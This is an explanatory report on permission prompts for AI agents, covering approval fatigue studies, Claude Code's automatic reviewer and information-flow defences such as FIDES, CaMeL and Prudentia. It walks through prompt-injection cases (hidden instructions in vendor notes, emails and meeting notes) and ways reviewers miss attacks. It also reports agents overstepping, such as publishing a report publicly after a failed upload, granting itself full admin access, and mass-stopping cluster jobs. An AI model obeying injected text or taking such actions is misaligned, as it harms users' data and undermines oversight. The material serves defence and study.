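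The broad categories may also have pushed people towards "ask". A participant who chose "never" for spending would have blocked the airport ride along with the lounge pass. This doesn't explain the rules on private information, where 23 of 35 people chose "ask" even though both actions were overreach and "never" would have blocked no legitimate action. But they couldn't have known that when they wrote the rule. Some people also changed their minds when the request arrived. In 56 cases, a participant had said beforehand that the assistant should never do something, then wrote an "ask" rule that covered it. Participants approved 24 of those actions.

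A real product would also have to work out which rule applies. The experiment used labels that Yan had checked by hand. In a separate test, a model categorized real tools from their descriptions, and a simulated "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have covered.

Yan suggests narrower rules, which the software could propose after repeated approvals. If Marta keeps approving messages to the same supplier, the software could offer to stop asking about that recipient but keep asking about new ones. The email to the strange address would still produce a prompt, and Marta would see few others.

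### Approval fatigue

After conducting interviews, Salerno and colleagues surveyed 115 software practitioners, a group that has used these prompts for longer than most people. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, just under half said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher, since people tend to flatter themselves in surveys. One interviewee complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. Another had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after many similar requests.

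They tire of some requests more than others. About three quarters said they look harder when an agent asks to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. Most also said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data (62%) or to email and other personal information (59%), which would rule out Marta's assistant. Yan's results suggest that people can relax these limits when they see a specific request, though Yan's participants were a different group.

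Software could show fewer permission prompts by learning what a person usually allows. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) reports a model that predicted people's permission decisions with 85.1% accuracy, and 94.4% for the predictions it was most confident about. But Salerno and colleagues warn that people may approve requests repeatedly out of habit, tiredness or deadline pressure. A system that learns from these approvals could predict them accurately and still allow things the user doesn't want.

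### Can asking less often be safer?

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, argues that every needless permission prompt uses up attention that a reviewer will need later for a dangerous request. The study used no human subjects. Turan labelled 125 actions by hand, had language models play three kinds of reviewer to see how far they agreed, and then simulated a reviewer who gets tired.

The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of requests, *ℓ*, reaches a capacity, *C*. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each request, to a minimum of 20%:

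*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 who saw every request let 57% of the dangerous actions through. When the software referred only the riskiest 64% of requests to the reviewer and allowed the rest, 42% of the dangerous actions got through.

Under the formula, asking less is safer only if something else is already fairly good at telling which requests are dangerous. Suppose Marta's assistant makes 100 requests in a day, and one of them, at a random point, is harmful. With a capacity of 25, she has about a 56% chance of catching it if she sees them all. If the software shows her only 40 requests, chosen at random, she is much more alert and would catch the harmful one 94% of the time if it were among them, but there is only a 40% chance that it is. Her overall chance drops to 38%. To do better than showing her everything, the software would have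 to include the harmful request among the 40 at least 60% of the time.

Turan also assumes that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes, and acknowledges that this is optimistic. In Yan's experiment, people who saw only 18 prompts approved 40% of the overreach. In a larger study by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. If people miss this much from the start, showing them fewer prompts will help less than the simulation predicts. Dropping prompts about plainly harmless actions still seems sensible, but the 64% figure isn't a sound basis for choosing settings.

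### What the approval screen shows

Even an attentive user can't properly judge an action if the approval prompt leaves out important information. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. User approval contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt told them too little (some reports involved both). The reports show how prompts fail, but not how often they fail in general, because people mostly post such reports when something has gone wrong. A typical prompt shows a command but not its effect on the user's files. For instance, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in that script, which the prompt doesn't show.

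The effect of approving a request sometimes depends on what the agent did several steps earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks fine, so nothing in the request shows that the file contains the raw rows.

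They tested four approval screens on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each screen. Everyone judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
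| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice case, the last screen showed the user's original words at the top. Text above the buttons explained that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor if sent. A separate recorder supplied these facts because an agent under an attacker's influence may describe its own actions misleadingly.

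Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Arranging those facts around the consequence reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated further 7.9 points after adjustment, but this gain is uncertain because the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. The arrangement didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where people approved 7 of 30 with either the log or the consequence screen.

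Twelve requests are too few to tire anyone, so the 55% result with the short description is good evidence that missing information is a problem separate from fatigue. However, the better screens took about twice as long to read, which would be hard to sustain over a hundred requests a day. Half the requests the volunteers saw were bad, whereas bad requests are rare in an office, so people there would probably be less suspicious.

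Hossain and colleagues also tested software that blocks suspicious actions without asking a person. It tracks which files each new file came from and compares the result with the user's instruction. With this automatic blocking, one agent did something unsafe in 6 of 120 test runs, down from 52. The number of legitimate tasks completed fell only from 104 to 100. The agents ran on small, older models in scripted scenarios, so these results may not apply to current products. The researchers suggest letting software decide the clear cases and having a person decide when the software lacks enough evidence.

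People can also approve or reject an agent's file changes after it makes them. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user has reviewed them. The agent can inspect what each command did and undo it. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as they did without YoloFS, with fewer interruptions.

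Undoing a change doesn't help once a secret has leaked, so YoloFS still asks for permission before an agent reads a sensitive file. With such a system, Marta's assistant could reorganise the whole shared drive and show her the result at the end of the day. It would still have to ask before emailing the contract, because she couldn't unsend the email.

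## Claude Code's move from manual approval to automatic review

Claude Code originally asked the user for approval before every file change and command. During 2026, Anthropic gave most of those decisions to a second model, the automatic reviewer. The company published figures on how many dangerous actions people and the reviewer each let through.

### How the default changed

Programmers who tired of the prompts could run Claude Code in a sandbox, which is safe but needs new settings for each new capability. They could also turn the prompts off with `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. Others kept the prompts but wrote rules that removed most of them. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule to allow some shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). Many of these rules allowed any command, or any script in a language such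 as Python, which has nearly the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. Without an automatic reviewer, many users would therefore have had no review.

Auto mode, which uses the reviewer, appeared in March 2026. *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that it was at first available only on Team plans, and only with an administrator's approval. It reached the Pro plan in May and became an option on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services in June. *PSA* (Hall, 2026) confirmed that it became the default for new sessions on several plans on 14 August. By 28 September, according to Anthropic's release notes (2026), interactive sessions on every plan and provider started in auto mode unless someone had chosen another setting. In late October, Anthropic began making it the default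 in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

Auto mode is one of six permission modes that Anthropic describes for Claude Code:

| Mode | What the agent can do without asking the user |
|---|---|
| Manual | Read files and run commands that only read |
| Accept edits | Also edit files in the project and run common file commands there |
| Plan | Research and write a plan, with no edits until the user approves it |
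| Auto | Whatever the user's rules or the automatic reviewer allow |
| Don't ask | Only what is already allowed; the software refuses the rest without a prompt |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything, with no review |

Programmers at Enterprise customers therefore started in auto mode by default at the start of December, though their administrators could set another default or turn auto mode off. Manual mode was still the default for organisations using Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health data, and for runs with nobody present. In those runs, the software refuses any call that needs approval unless the developer has arranged for a rule or program to approve it. Anthropic had made auto mode the default for some of these runs on 29 September, but reversed the change on 16 October.

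The company has moved more slowly with Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* explains that new tasks on Enterprise plans still start in "Manually approve" mode, except in the side panel of the Chrome browser. Marta's assistant resembles Cowork more than Claude Code, so at a large company with an Enterprise plan she would probably still see approval prompts.

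### Which actions reach the reviewer

In auto mode, the harness sorts the agent's tool calls before the reviewer judges any of them. Anthropic describes three routes:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as opening and searching files, run at once. So do actions that the user's own narrow rules allow. The harness sets aside very broad rules while auto mode is on, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the review.
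2. Edits to files inside the project also run at once. Programmers keep their projects under version control, which stores earlier versions, so they can inspect the edits later and undo them.
3. Everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

There are exceptions. For example, an edit to Claude Code's own settings normally goes to the reviewer even if the file is inside the project, because an agent that could change its settings could loosen its own limits.

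The reviewer has a fast stage and a reasoning stage. The fast stage gives a one-word answer and is instructed to block if in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. If not, the reasoning stage works through the same material step by step and makes the final decision. Most actions pass the fast stage, so the slower reasoning stage is needed only occasionally.

Neither stage receives the agent's explanations or the results of its tool calls. The reviewer gets the user's messages, the agent's proposed action and earlier calls, and now also the project's standing instructions. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly agreed. It leaves out tool results because prompt injections arrive in them. If a file contains an instruction to post the user's passwords to a web address,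 the instruction can't influence the reviewer directly, because the reviewer doesn't receive the file. The reviewer does receive the agent's attempt to post the passwords, which the user never requested. A separate filter scans tool results and adds a warning for the agent if they look like an injection.

This design withholds some useful information from the reviewer. If the agent tries to cancel job `abc123` and the user never mentioned that number, the reviewer can't determine whether the agent looked it up or invented it. In Anthropic's tests, adding the agent's text and the tool results made the reviewer worse on cases of overreach, perhaps because the agent's framing influenced it. The reviewer had the fewest misses when given only the tool calls, but it then blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

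When an agent delegates work to another agent, an unauthorised action can seem authorised because the first agent's instructions look to the second agent like a user's request. The reviewer therefore checks the task before the second agent starts, while it can still compare the task with what the real user wrote. It checks again when the second agent returns its work, in case an injection took over that agent during the task.

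### Trusted places and valid consent

By default, the reviewer trusts only the project folder and the online copies already linked to it. The company's own cloud storage counts as external until someone adds it to the settings. The reviewer also doesn't trust online copies that the agent links during the session, because otherwise the agent could create its own trusted destination.

In March the reviewer had more than twenty rules against actions such as destroying or leaking data, weakening security, relying on untrusted code or services, and interfering with other people's work. Anthropic has since changed some of them. The March rules blocked the agent from sending code straight to a project's main branch, the version everyone shares. According to the November documentation, the reviewer allows this by default but still blocks the agent from merging a pull request (a proposed set of changes)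 that no person has approved.

An action also needs the user's consent, which the reviewer interprets narrowly. A question such as "can we fix this?" doesn't count as permission to make the repair. In a case from Anthropic's incident log, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. To lift a block, the user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, "you can force-push" doesn't allow the agent to overwrite a branch's history, because it doesn't name the branch.

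Users can add their own limits by writing "don't push" or "wait until I review" in the conversation. The reviewer then blocks actions that would break those limits, even if its standard rules allow them. But it rereads the limits from the conversation each time, so compaction can delete them, as probably happened to Summer Yue's instruction about her inbox. Anthropic recommends a rule in the settings for any limit that has to hold.

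Some blocks stay in place even if the user objects. Anthropic designed the reviewer never to approve exfiltration, such as sending code or secrets to an outside service. A user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command personally, and organisations can add similar bans. These bans are less dependable than those in ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode because a model has to detect the leak before it can block it.

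The harness itself checks for commands that would delete something like the user's whole home folder. In the terminal, auto mode prompts the user about such a command and blocks it if nobody answers within two minutes.

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the harness goes back to asking the user. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. This limit stops an agent from trying one variation after another until one gets through. It works less well in unattended runs. In the March design, these runs ended at the limit, but according to the current documentation, the agent keeps working without the blocked action, so it can presumably keep trying others.

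### The trade-off between the two stages

In March Anthropic published error rates for the fast stage alone and for both stages together:

| | Harmless actions blocked, of 10,000 real tool calls | Overreach missed, of 52 real cases | Exfiltration missed, of 1,000 invented attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage reviews only the actions that the fast stage blocks, so it can't catch dangerous actions that the fast stage allowed. It can also add misses by wrongly releasing dangerous actions that the fast stage blocked. But it removes nearly all the false alarms. Out of 10,000 harmless calls, the fast stage would block about 850, and the reasoning stage releases about 810 of them.

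Those false alarms would make auto mode hard to use. At a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, an agent that made 200 harmless calls would be blocked about 17 times, close to the limit at which auto mode returns to the user. At 0.4%, it would be blocked less than once on average. Users who saw 17 needless blocks in a session might well go back to skipping permissions, and then nothing would stop the overreach. Accepting more misses in exchange for far fewer interruptions is therefore defensible on safety grounds too, provided those users would otherwise have turned the protection off.

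The 17% figure is rough because it represents about nine of 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they exclude any overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions, but every change did more harm than good. The launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, also warned that the reviewer might allow risky actions if the user's intent was ambiguous or if the reviewer had too little information about the surrounding systems.

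Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting invented attacks into real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the automatic reviewer more information about its surroundings, such as whether the destination for some code is public. Apollo then tested the updated reviewer on attacks it had not shared with Anthropic. The reviewer caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Anthropic reports that the miss rate across the shared and withheld attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

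That 7% can't be compared directly with the 17% from March, because Apollo's attacks were deliberately malicious and the March cases came from agents trying to help. The default reviewer has also changed from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, so the rate for overreach may be different now.

### The study of 1,053 testers

To compare the reviewer with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. Anthropic also ran auto mode on the same commands.

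The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also gives the number of commands that only one of them stopped, and the rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both a person and the reviewer would have stopped only six more commands than the reviewer alone, 943 instead of 937, raising the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. People refused 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands that got past the reviewer seem to have been harder for people to spot as well.

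The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. The decline looks like approval fatigue, which accounts for only a small part of the testers' failure to stop dangerous commands. If they had all stayed at 17%, they would have refused about 179 commands and still let through more than 870.

People did much better in Yan's experiment and with Hossain and colleagues' best screen, but bad requests were common in both studies. Anthropic's testers met a single dangerous command among many ordinary ones while concentrating on something else. That is closer to a programmer's normal day, so 13.6% is probably the better guide to how people perform at work, though it is a poor guide to what they can do when they expect bad requests.

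However, the testers had no code of their own at stake. A programmer may read a prompt more carefully when the command could delete a database they are responsible for. The test also measured only how many dangerous commands each side stopped, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Auto mode doesn't block everything, but its 0.4% false alarm rate was measured on an earlier version with different data.

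Anthropic was studying its own product, and it published the result to justify a new default. Still, the gap is 75 percentage points, and these weaknesses seem unlikely to explain most of it. The comparison applies to people who approve prompts the way these testers did. Someone who reads every command closely could do much better than 13.6%, and Anthropic conceded in March that for such a person auto mode was "arguably a regression".

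### Approvals and harm in ordinary use

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most requests are harmless and a careful reader would approve those too, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) suggests that users most want to exercise judgement over the overall strategy.

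The two rates measure different things, though. Rejecting a plan in Claude Code means choosing "No, keep planning" and saying what to change, so many rejections are probably ordinary editing. The rejections still show that users engage with plans. A programmer can quickly see that a plan takes the wrong approach, but a long shell command takes effort to understand and usually turns out to be fine.

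Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. It started with sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model scored each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant something at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity.

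These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often ordinary sessions end in harm. The comparison also depends on how often the safety systems flagged each kind of session. If they flagged auto mode sessions three times as often, auto mode would have produced slightly more serious harm per session overall, despite its lower percentage. Auto mode was also still optional, so the people who chose it may have been more experienced, or may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. Either would make manual approval look worse than it is.

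The same problem affects the gain in output. Among Team and Enterprise customers that adopted auto mode, people who used it submitted about 25% more pull requests than those who didn't. Fewer interruptions probably explain some of the difference, but keen programmers may have switched first. The number of pull requests also doesn't measure their quality.

Anthropic's own staff use auto mode by default, and the company describes three actions that it stopped:

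- An upload to an internal drive failed, so Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.
- During a long session, Claude tried to stop programs across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster. It had also queued deletions that would have shut down hundreds of processors in the middle of training runs.
- Someone asked for read-only access to billing information, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account.

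Anthropic mentions no attacker in any of these cases. The failed upload resembles the case where OpenAI's agents put a spreadsheet on a public service, except that here the reviewer blocked the transfer and Claude asked the user what to do next. Anthropic chose these examples as successes and published no matching list of what the reviewer missed, so they show what it can catch but not how reliably.

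### Decisions that people still keep

Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but objects that it would have let through 11% of dangerous commands. How much this matters depends on how often agents attempt such commands. If it happens once in every 1,000 sessions, a company with 10,000 sessions a day would face ten dangerous commands daily, and about one would get past the reviewer. An attacker could exceed that 11% rate by looking for the kinds of commands the reviewer misses. No injection succeeded against auto mode in the Trajectory Labs evaluation, which is reassuring on this point, but the evaluation tested a fixed set of attacks.

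Willison would prefer to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Users can combine the two approaches, because Claude Code's sandbox works alongside auto mode. The reviewer decides whether a command should run, and the sandbox limits what the command can access if the reviewer wrongly approves it.

Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that a business depends on. Some of its customers already do this. For the Anthropic article *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed staff at three companies that like auto mode. Chad Kunsman of the software company Gusto switches out of auto mode when a session can change live infrastructure, and checks each call by hand. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all his own coding but reads Claude's reviews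 of colleagues' code before they go out.

Evan Magnussen of Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages because he doesn't want Claude to communicate with other people for him. With the same settings, Marta's assistant could search her files and draft a reply to the supplier without interrupting her. She would have to approve only the email, instead of answering dozens of prompts.

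Programmers may also be giving up some of the later checks. Auto mode lets an agent edit project files freely because someone can review the edits before they join the shared code. In November Anthropic released a test version of Claude Ship, which can take over part of that review. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) explains that a team writes a policy stating which changes Claude may approve and which need a person. Anthropic recommends that most customers first run Claude Ship without letting its approvals take effect.

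The Claude Code team uses automated review as part of a broader process. Its merged pull requests more than doubled between June and September, and the share it later reversed fell by more than 40%. This is encouraging, but reversals include only the mistakes the team noticed. With auto mode and Claude Ship together, Claude could write and approve a routine change without anyone reading the code, if the team's policy allowed it.

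## Microsoft's Prudentia and approval based on where data came from

Claude Code's automatic reviewer judges whether an action looks dangerous, and it is sometimes wrong. Prudentia, a research agent from Microsoft, instead applies fixed rules about who could have written the data behind an action and who may read it. It needs a person's approval only when an action breaks these rules. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) present Prudentia in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* as a way to keep firm protection against prompt injection while interrupting the user less.

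### Labels and the two rules

Prudentia relies on information-flow control, a method computer scientists developed in the 1970s for ordinary programs. Each piece of data has one label marking it as trusted or untrusted, depending on whether an outsider could have written it, and another marking it as public or secret. Software attaches the labels when the data arrives, and nothing the model writes can change them.

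When the agent combines data, the result takes the stricter trust label and the stricter secrecy label. A summary of a trusted contract and an untrusted email is untrusted, and text based on a public price list and a secret contract is secret. Nobody can tell exactly which parts of its context a model drew on, so once an untrusted email is in the context, the software treats everything the model writes afterwards as untrusted.

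The secrecy label can also be a list of people. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give the example of one document that A, B and C may read and another that B, C and D may read. Only B and C may read a text based on both. They then set two rules:

- **Trusted action:** the agent may take a consequential action only if it chose that action in a trusted context.
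- **Permitted flow:** the agent may send data only to people who may read it.

Suppose Marta asks her assistant to read the supplier's email and tell the supplier whether their contract allows the price rise. The email contains the hidden paragraph about the rival's contract.

1. Marta's request is trusted, so the context starts out trusted.
2. The assistant opens the supplier's email, and the context becomes untrusted. Marta and the supplier may read the email.
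3. The assistant opens the supplier's contract, which the same two people may read. The context stays untrusted.
4. The assistant requests a reply to the supplier. This breaks the first rule but satisfies the second.
5. If the model obeys the hidden paragraph instead, it opens the rival's contract, which only Marta and the rival may read. Marta is now the only person who may read everything in the context. An email to the attacker's address breaks both rules, so the software stops it without having to recognise the attack.

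Kolluri and colleagues require tools that send data out to satisfy only one of the two rules, so the reply in step 4 needs no approval. They reason that a user probably intends any disclosure the agent makes in a trusted context, and that in an untrusted context the second rule still prevents theft. But the hidden paragraph could still make the assistant tell the supplier that Marta accepts the 4% rise, and that email would go out without her approval because it contains only information the supplier may read. A company could require both rules, but then Marta would have to approve every reply the assistant wrote after reading outside mail.

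The second rule can also catch leaks that involve no attacker. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to handle unanswered emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco has written to ask for them, though he isn't supposed to have them yet. Once the agent has read both emails, only Alex may read what it writes, so it can't answer Marco by itself. It could have answered him if Priya had copied him on her email.

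### Hiding untrusted text from the planning model

If a system relies on labels alone, a single outside email makes the rest of the session untrusted. Researchers have tried to avoid this by hiding outside text from the model that chooses the agent's actions.

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed using two models. A privileged model has the tools but never receives outside text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. Ordinary software passes material between them. If Marta asks for a summary of her latest email, the software fetches the message and stores it as `$VAR1`. The privileged model requests a summary of `$VAR1`, the quarantined model writes one, and the software stores it as `$VAR2`. The privileged model then has the software show `$VAR2` to Marta, without receiving any text from the email or the summary.

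The privileged model may receive outside information only if the software can check it, such as a choice from a fixed list of categories. So it can't carry out a task whose steps are written in an email, unless a category is enough to choose between them. Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and it fails if the user pastes an attacker's text into the chat.

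In March 2025 Google DeepMind published a system called CaMeL and described a flaw in Willison's design. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes DeepMind's example, in which a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document he requested at a meeting. Bob's address is in the meeting notes, so the quarantined model has to find it. If an attacker has put an instruction in the notes, that model may return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then sends the document to the attacker, although it never read the instruction.

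CaMeL's planning model receives only the user's request and turns it into a short program. The software that runs the program records where each value came from. Because the address came from the notes, the software sends the document only if the address is trusted under the user's rules, and otherwise asks the user.

The program can contain branches, such as "if the email asks for a meeting, create one", but the model has to write them before any data arrives, so it can't complete a task that needs steps it didn't foresee. This is a serious problem for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built such an agent. Its plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four for CaMeL on office tasks, and it kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could also influence which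 branch it followed, for instance with an advert that looked like a cookie notice, because the plan already included a step for dismissing such notices.

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, hides less data from the planning model. The model receives trusted data directly, and the software replaces a value with a name only if the value would make the model's context untrusted or more secret. The model may open a hidden value, but its context then takes on that value's labels, and the rules restrict what the model can do next.

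FIDES can also ask the quarantined model for a very short answer. For example, if the task is to add a meeting to the calendar when an email requests one, the planning model needs only a yes or no, which is too short to carry an attacker's instruction. The quarantined model then extracts the date and names, and the software passes them straight to the calendar. An attacker could still create a false meeting, but couldn't make the agent do anything else. FIDES can't complete a task such as "pay the bill as this file instructs" by itself if the file is untrusted. The model has to open the file to learn what to do, and the first rule then blocks the payment.

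### What the earlier systems cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts. With the rules off, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent running GPT-4o, and 21 succeeded against FIDES. No attacks succeeded against either agent when the rules were on. The guarantee therefore comes from the rules, and hiding text mainly lets the agent complete more tasks while following them.

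It still got less done than an unprotected agent. Kolluri and colleagues put the loss in earlier systems at up to 30% on AgentDojo, with larger losses on some kinds of task. On the Slack tasks, the unprotected agent completed 93.3%, FIDES completed 47.6%, and an ordinary agent under the same rules completed 20%. CaMeL lost less. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that it completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. CaMeL also used nearly three times as much text.

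Kolluri and colleagues object that such comparisons of protected and unprotected agents are unfair. In these tests, the protected agent had to finish without human help, while the unprotected one acted freely. Many real agents stop for approval before consequential actions, and the results didn't count those interruptions.

### One endorsement instead of ten approvals

Prudentia is built on FIDES and enforces the same rules, but also shows them to the planning model. Each tool's description states which rule applies, and the model keeps track of whether its context is still trusted, so it can predict which steps would need approval and look for a way to avoid them. The model is instructed to explain why it needs hidden text, and to list the actions that would follow, before opening it. In doing so, it often finds that the quarantined model can do the job instead.

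Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, which changes its label from untrusted to trusted. Suppose a colleague emails Marta a to-do list with ten items, each requiring a consequential action. The email is genuine, but the software labels it untrusted. If the agent opens it with that label, the context becomes untrusted and Marta has to approve all ten actions. If she endorses the email first, the context stays trusted and the agent completes the list after one interruption.

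Sometimes the agent needs neither endorsement nor approval. In one AgentDojo task, the user wants a summary of the day's appointments and a link for resetting a password. Prudentia opened the calendar entries and the email without asking for endorsement because it only had to show the user what they contained. This made its context untrusted, but it took no consequential action afterward.

Endorsement applies only to trust. Kolluri and colleagues considered an equivalent for secrecy but rejected it, because whether someone should receive private information usually depends on the situation. The agent has to ask about each such disclosure separately.

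### Counting interventions

To measure how much an agent depends on people, Kolluri and colleagues use two figures. The first is the total number of human interventions on tasks the agent completes. The second is the share of all tasks that it completes with at most *k* interventions each:

share at *k* = (completed tasks that needed *k* interventions or fewer) ÷ (all tasks)

Suppose an agent completes three tasks, which need 0, 1 and 3 interventions, for a total of 4. The share of tasks that need at most *k* interventions is 1/3 when *k* is 0, 2/3 when *k* is 1 or 2, and 1 when *k* is 3.

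If the agent also fails a fourth task, the total is still 4, but the shares fall to 1/4, 1/2, 1/2 and 3/4. The total can therefore make an agent look better than it is when it fails the hard tasks, because it would have needed the most help on those.

No people took part in the tests. The researchers counted the actions that would have needed a person's approval and assumed the person would have agreed. They left failed tasks out of the count because a real user would probably have refused some requests or given up.

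### Results on AgentDojo and WASP

Kolluri and colleagues compared Prudentia with FIDES and with an ordinary agent that needs approval for every consequential action. The table gives averages over five runs of AgentDojo.

| Model | Interventions: ordinary agent | Interventions: FIDES | Interventions: Prudentia | Tasks completed with none: ordinary agent | Tasks completed with none: FIDES | Tasks completed with none: Prudentia |
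|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.4 | 7.8 | 23.8 | 28.0% | 50.3% | 42.5% |
| o3-mini | 48.2 | 18.8 | 16.4 | 24.3% | 50.1% | 59.1% |
| o4-mini | 48.6 | 36.8 | 19.2 | 32.8% | 53.2% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5 | 52.0 | 41.3 | 7.3 | 35.1% | 57.1% | 72.7% |

The paper's headline result, that Prudentia needs up to 1.9 times fewer interventions than FIDES, comes from o4-mini. The improvement with o3-mini was small. With GPT-5, the strongest model tested, FIDES needed more than five times as many interventions as Prudentia. Prudentia completed 80.0% of tasks with GPT-5 when interventions were unlimited, slightly more than either alternative.

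With GPT-4o, the only non-reasoning model of the four, Prudentia needed three times as many interventions as FIDES and completed fewer tasks without help. The paper's claim of a consistent reduction is therefore true only of the reasoning models. Planning around the rules probably takes more skill than GPT-4o has, and the GPT-5 result suggests the method will work better as models improve.

Labels help even without a new kind of agent. When the researchers added labels and rules to the ordinary agent on o3-mini, interventions fell from 48.2 to 32.4 and the agent completed the same number of tasks.

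Prudentia's extra planning raises the average cost of a task on GPT-4o from between 1.5 and 3.3 US cents with FIDES to between 3.9 and 6.3 cents. The extra cost seems low if it saves an office worker even one interruption.

The ordinary agent stops for approval at every consequential action, and many people no longer work that way. Like Prudentia, Claude Code's auto mode asks much less often. Prudentia's advantage over auto mode would be its guarantee against prompt injection. Kolluri and colleagues didn't measure which of the two interrupts people more.

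WASP tests web-browsing agents on imitations of Reddit and the code-sharing site GitLab. In each of its 84 test cases, the user wants the agent to post a comment or upvote a post, while an attacker tries to divert it with text on the page. These attacks diverted the ordinary agent in 15% to 29% of cases on GitLab and 36% to 61% on Reddit, depending on the model. That agent needed an average of 1.0 to 3.7 approvals per task. Prudentia needed none, no attack diverted it, and with each of the four models it completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent.

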